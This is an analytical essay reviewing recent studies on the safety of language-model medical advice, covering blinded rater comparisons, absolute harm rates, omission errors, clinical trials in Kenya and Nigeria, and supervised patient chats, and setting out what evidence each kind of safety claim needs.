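Raters judge what a reply would probably do to a patient they have only read about. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested such judgments at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was written with AI help.

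Academic doctors also rated the two plans for 59 of the patients. They had the physician's notes and the test results but had never met the patients. The table shows how the plans with AI help compared with those without it, in percentage points.

| Judgment on the same 59 patients | Academic doctors, from the notes | Physicians who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
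| Plan could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plan could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four differences the academic doctors found are statistically significant, and none of the physicians' are. With only 59 patients, the physicians' estimates are imprecise, and the researchers had chosen these patients because the physicians' ratings of them were unusual. But the results were similar in the larger sample of 450 patients. The physicians found an error in 64% of the plans written without AI help, which left plenty of room for improvement, but in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans. They guessed somewhat better than chance which plan was written with AI help, but they tended to favour the one they thought was assisted, so a dislike of AI doesn't explain why they saw so little benefit.

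This doesn't prove that the academic doctors were wrong. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that the patients would keep up a more aggressive treatment. The study's laboratory tests can't show who was right, because they were for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. The AI's advice led the health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, with no significant gain in the number of cases found for any of the three.

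Abaluck and colleagues compared a clinician with and without AI, rather than a chatbot with a clinician. But like most blinded raters, their academic doctors had not examined the patients, and they and the doctors who had leaned in opposite directions on which plan was less harmful.

### One patient, many replies

A rate per reply also understates what happens to someone who keeps asking. If each of n replies has a chance p of being seriously harmful, then

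chance of at least one seriously harmful reply = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a woman with diabetes gets 300 replies a year from a chatbot, and one in 1,000 of its replies is seriously harmful. Her chance of getting at least one such reply in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If her doctor has the same rate but sends her only ten messages a year, the chance is 1%. The two would look equally safe in a blinded comparison, because it measures harm per reply. A patient who uses a chatbot more often than she would write to a doctor gets more of its errors, as well as more of its good advice.

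The formula applies only if the replies are independent, meaning that one harmful reply doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that gets a patient's condition wrong in March will probably get it wrong again in April. In the most extreme case, one patient in 1,000 gets only harmful replies and everyone else gets none. The chance of being affected is then 0.1% instead of 26%, although the total number of harmful replies is the same. For most chatbots the chance is presumably somewhere between these two figures, and it can only be measured by following the same people over many conversations.

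### Good advice, badly used

Patients may not get good advice out of a chatbot that is capable of giving it, or may not follow the advice they get. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group did not. The researchers say that language models do well on medical benchmarks but that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. These models are now old, and people who imagine a headache may describe it less well than people who have one. But people could have the same difficulty with newer models, and raters who see only a well-formed question and a finished reply cannot detect it.

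Clinicians can misuse advice too. The health workers in Kano said the AI helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Having a clinician check the AI's advice is a weak safeguard if the clinician can't tell good advice from bad.

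### Compared with what?

The relative rate is still useful despite these gaps in the argument, because a patient has to choose between a chatbot and whatever other care she can get, which is never perfect. She can't judge which is better from the chatbot's harm rate alone. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in 3% of cases and the only clinic in reach does so in 6%, refusing to use the chatbot because 3% is too high would leave her worse off.

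A harm rate needs a comparison, and *First, do NOHARM* includes one in which nobody acts on the patient's problem. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than the advice of any model tested. Delay can harm patients too, but this comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the patients had a primary care doctor who would presumably have done something while waiting for a specialist.

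Ordinary clinical practice can also fail an absolute safety standard. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of clinicians' first notes. A health ministry that closed every service with safety concerns in more than 5% of consultations would have to close these clinics, which would be unlikely to make their patients safer. Anyone who sets a strict limit for chatbots should at least check whether local clinicians would meet it.

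The relative rate, however, is only as informative as the alternative it compares the chatbot with. A chatbot consulted at two in the morning may replace a web search, a call for an ambulance or a night's wait rather than a clinician's written reply. Doing no worse than a bad clinic may justify using the chatbot there, but it doesn't show buyers elsewhere that the chatbot is safe. A health service also needs the absolute rate to estimate how many harmful replies to expect and how many people to employ to catch them.

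### Harm without a clinician to compare

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, by Draelos and colleagues, measures absolute rates of problematic and unsafe replies. The researchers put 222 questions on internal medicine, women's health and children's health to four public chatbots, mostly between September and December 2024. For each question, one physician judged all four replies without knowing which chatbot had written which. Physicians found 21.6% of the replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama, almost all of them from version 3.1. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

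Some of these replies were dangerous regardless of what a clinician would have written. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could give the baby an infection that is often fatal in infants. More than one chatbot suggested giving water to babies, which can kill them. A relative rate would have hidden these replies if the study had paired them with even worse ones.

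The percentages are harder to interpret. Raters judged a reply acceptable if it was as good as what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write, so they were comparing it with a reply they had to imagine. The most common fault was not asking about the patient's history. Clinicians often don't ask in writing either. In the Dartmouth study, only 5% of the replies clinicians sent contained a question about symptoms. Those clinicians could see the patient's record and may have needed to ask less, but some of their replies would probably have failed the same test.

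Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often physicians' answers are unsafe, but suggest that the rate is probably "far below five percent". Two other studies suggest that this estimate is optimistic. Reviewers judged 4.6% of physicians' decisions potentially harmful in the urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, and 13% of specialists' answers in the radiation oncology study by Dennstädt and colleagues. Those reviewers defined harm differently, so their figures can't replace the missing comparison with physicians.

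The argument from scale doesn't depend on that comparison. About 43 million people in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If their questions resemble the 222 in the study, an unsafe rate of 5% would mean more than two million unsafe replies a month.

*AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a 2026 report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, describes a study in which researchers wrote questions to steer chatbots towards misinformation. Experts found about half of the answers problematic. With questions chosen this way, the result doesn't show how often ordinary users get a poor answer or whether chatbots have got worse since 2024.

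### Harm by omission

*First, do NOHARM*, first released in December 2025, combines an absolute measure of harm with a human comparison. It uses 100 requests for a specialist's advice. For each request, eight language models suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take, and physicians condensed the suggestions into a total of 4,249 actions across all the requests. Three physicians then scored each action from 1 to 9.

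Leaving out an action scored 9 could cause severe harm, as could carrying out an action scored 1. Scores of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and actions scored 4 to 6 don't count either way. For a simple urinary infection, a model would lose points for failing to recommend a urine test or for recommending opioids for the pain. A language model matches each reply to the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

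A July 2026 version of the paper covers 20 recent models and four AI tools built for clinicians. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

That last figure matters for blinded comparison because omissions are the errors raters are most likely to miss when the clinician has made them too. The figure may be somewhat inflated, since the grading model often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not consider part of the specialist's job. Even so, a study will miss much of the danger if raters are asked only whether a reply contains anything harmful. Raters need a list, written beforehand,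 of what a safe reply to each message must include.

The human comparison is a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below those of many AI systems alone. Many physicians made little use of GPT-5.4. Those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and they often left out good recommendations from it. If they had added all of its useful advice to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 alone.

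The scoring favours whoever writes down the most relevant actions, and a busy doctor may do things she doesn't write down, so the scores don't establish that the physicians were the main problem. The list of actions also began with suggestions from language models, which could help systems that think of the same things. The finding that physicians ignored good advice is more secure because it rests on the chat transcripts, and it means that a low harm rate for a model's replies doesn't carry over to the plans doctors make with its help.

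### Live use in Kenya

The tool in the Kenyan study, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and gave clinicians feedback when they pressed a button in the patient's electronic record. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the consultations, from July to September 2024, and found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had followed 25 of these fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final record in some form.

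According to the abstract, the tool also "fully mitigated" a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 consultations (8.0%). In the detailed results, however, it removed the risk fully in only 67 of these (4.6%) and partly in the other 51. The tool added harmful advice in 67 consultations, which equals the number of full removals but is fewer than the 118 full and partial removals combined. The paper doesn't compare the seriousness of the risks the tool reduced with that of the harmful advice it added.

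Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the helpful advice. A difference in effort can explain at least part of this gap. When the researchers reviewed the recommendations with a major safety concern, they found that in most the AI had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician follows such advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually takes some work. The endorsement is still a failure, because the tool was there to catch the mistake, but the AI didn't persuade the clinician to make it. If the gap also reflects a real preference for bad advice, a harm rate for the model's replies would badly understate the danger of using it.

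Follow-up found no patient harmed by the 115 recommendations, but the study had no control group, so it cannot show how the patients would have done without the tool. Two later studies at the same chain of clinics had control groups. In one, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), clinicians with a newer version of the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by physicians who read the records. The research team included staff of the clinics and of OpenAI.

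The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured what happened to the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, to work with or without the tool. Reviewers again preferred the records made with AI, and the odds that they found a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

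The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. After adjustment for this and for differences between the officers, the odds ratio is 0.77 in favour of the AI, but the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

Better records may still mean better care. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and two weeks may be too short to see the benefit of a correct diagnosis. But the trial shows that a clear gain in experts' ratings does not always come with a clear improvement in patients' health.

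The trial provides little evidence about severe harm. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital, and the independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare. They also warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety, although they describe the AI assistance as "safe" in their abstract.

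### A physician watching every chat

In the Kenyan studies, a clinician always stood between the AI and the patient, but Brodeur and colleagues let AMIE talk to patients directly. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. It asked about their symptoms and told them which diagnoses they might discuss with their clinician.

A physician watched each chat through a shared screen, with instructions to step in if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient wanted to stop. No chat had to end early, but physicians spoke to patients on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. An unsupervised chatbot would have to handle the first two correctly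 on its own.

Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. These patients were also at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and all of them had an appointment within days. After each chat, the physician also corrected any errors. The study was meant to show that AMIE can work under close supervision, and it does. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether talking to AMIE left patients better or worse off.

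In the study's blinded comparison of plans, evaluators saw no significant difference in safety between AMIE's treatment plans and the clinicians', and rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. But the researchers stored AMIE's plans only for this comparison and no patient saw them, so the ratings concern advice that nobody could act on. Many of the clinicians had also read AMIE's conversation with the patient before making their own plans, so AMIE may have helped the clinicians it was compared with.

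### A trial without a clinician's reply

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had no physician watching. From November 2025 to May 2026, 802 adults in the United States used a Google app to prepare for a medical appointment. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that led them through a structured preparation or to a control chatbot with minimal instructions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study compares two ways of instructing one model and can't show whether either would do better or worse than a nurse.

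Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 272 of the conversations. They rated safety as good at every step in 93.7% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 96.4% with the control. The paper concludes that safety was similarly high. The difference is not statistically significant, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 8 percentage points in the control's favour to 3 in the structured chatbot's, so the structured chatbot could still be less safe. A middling score could also keep a conversation out of the "good" category, so the percentage outside it is not a rate of harm.

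The clinicians rated only conversations in which the participant finished the preparation, and 42% of participants' conversations ended before that. Some people may have left because the chatbot misunderstood them or repeated questions. Comparisons with clinicians could also miss such failures if they exclude dialogues that patients abandon.

People who used the structured chatbot were more likely to feel prepared for their visit (73.8% against 57.0%). But Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the participants' ratings and any of the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A patient's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the advice was sound. It is unclear whether the preparation led to better visits, because only 59 of the follow-up responses came from people who had already seen a clinician.

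### What each claim needs

A developer with a low worse-than-clinician rate may want to make any of the five claims below. They are listed from easiest to hardest to support, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the studies offer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the model's replies | Blinded pairwise judgments on a random sample of real messages, with ties allowed and source guesses recorded | Many comparisons, though few with all of these features |
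| The replies are no worse on average | A margin set in advance, an interval for the difference that stays within it, and clinician replies like those patients would otherwise get | Mostly findings of "no significant difference", as for the safety of AMIE's plans |
| The replies are rarely harmful | A harm rating for every reply, including ties; a list of what each reply must not omit; about 3,000 dialogues without severe harm to claim a rate below 0.1% | *First, do NOHARM*: potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
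| Patients can safely use the chatbot unsupervised | Whole conversations with its real users, including those who give up; observers who step in only to prevent harm and count each time as a failure; follow-up of what people did next | Nothing sufficient: physicians watched and corrected AMIE, and Tan and colleagues followed up few participants |
| The chatbot improves patients' health | A randomised trial against the care patients would otherwise get, with health outcomes and enough patients to detect a worthwhile difference | Agweyu and colleagues: no clear effect, from a tool for clinicians and not for patients |
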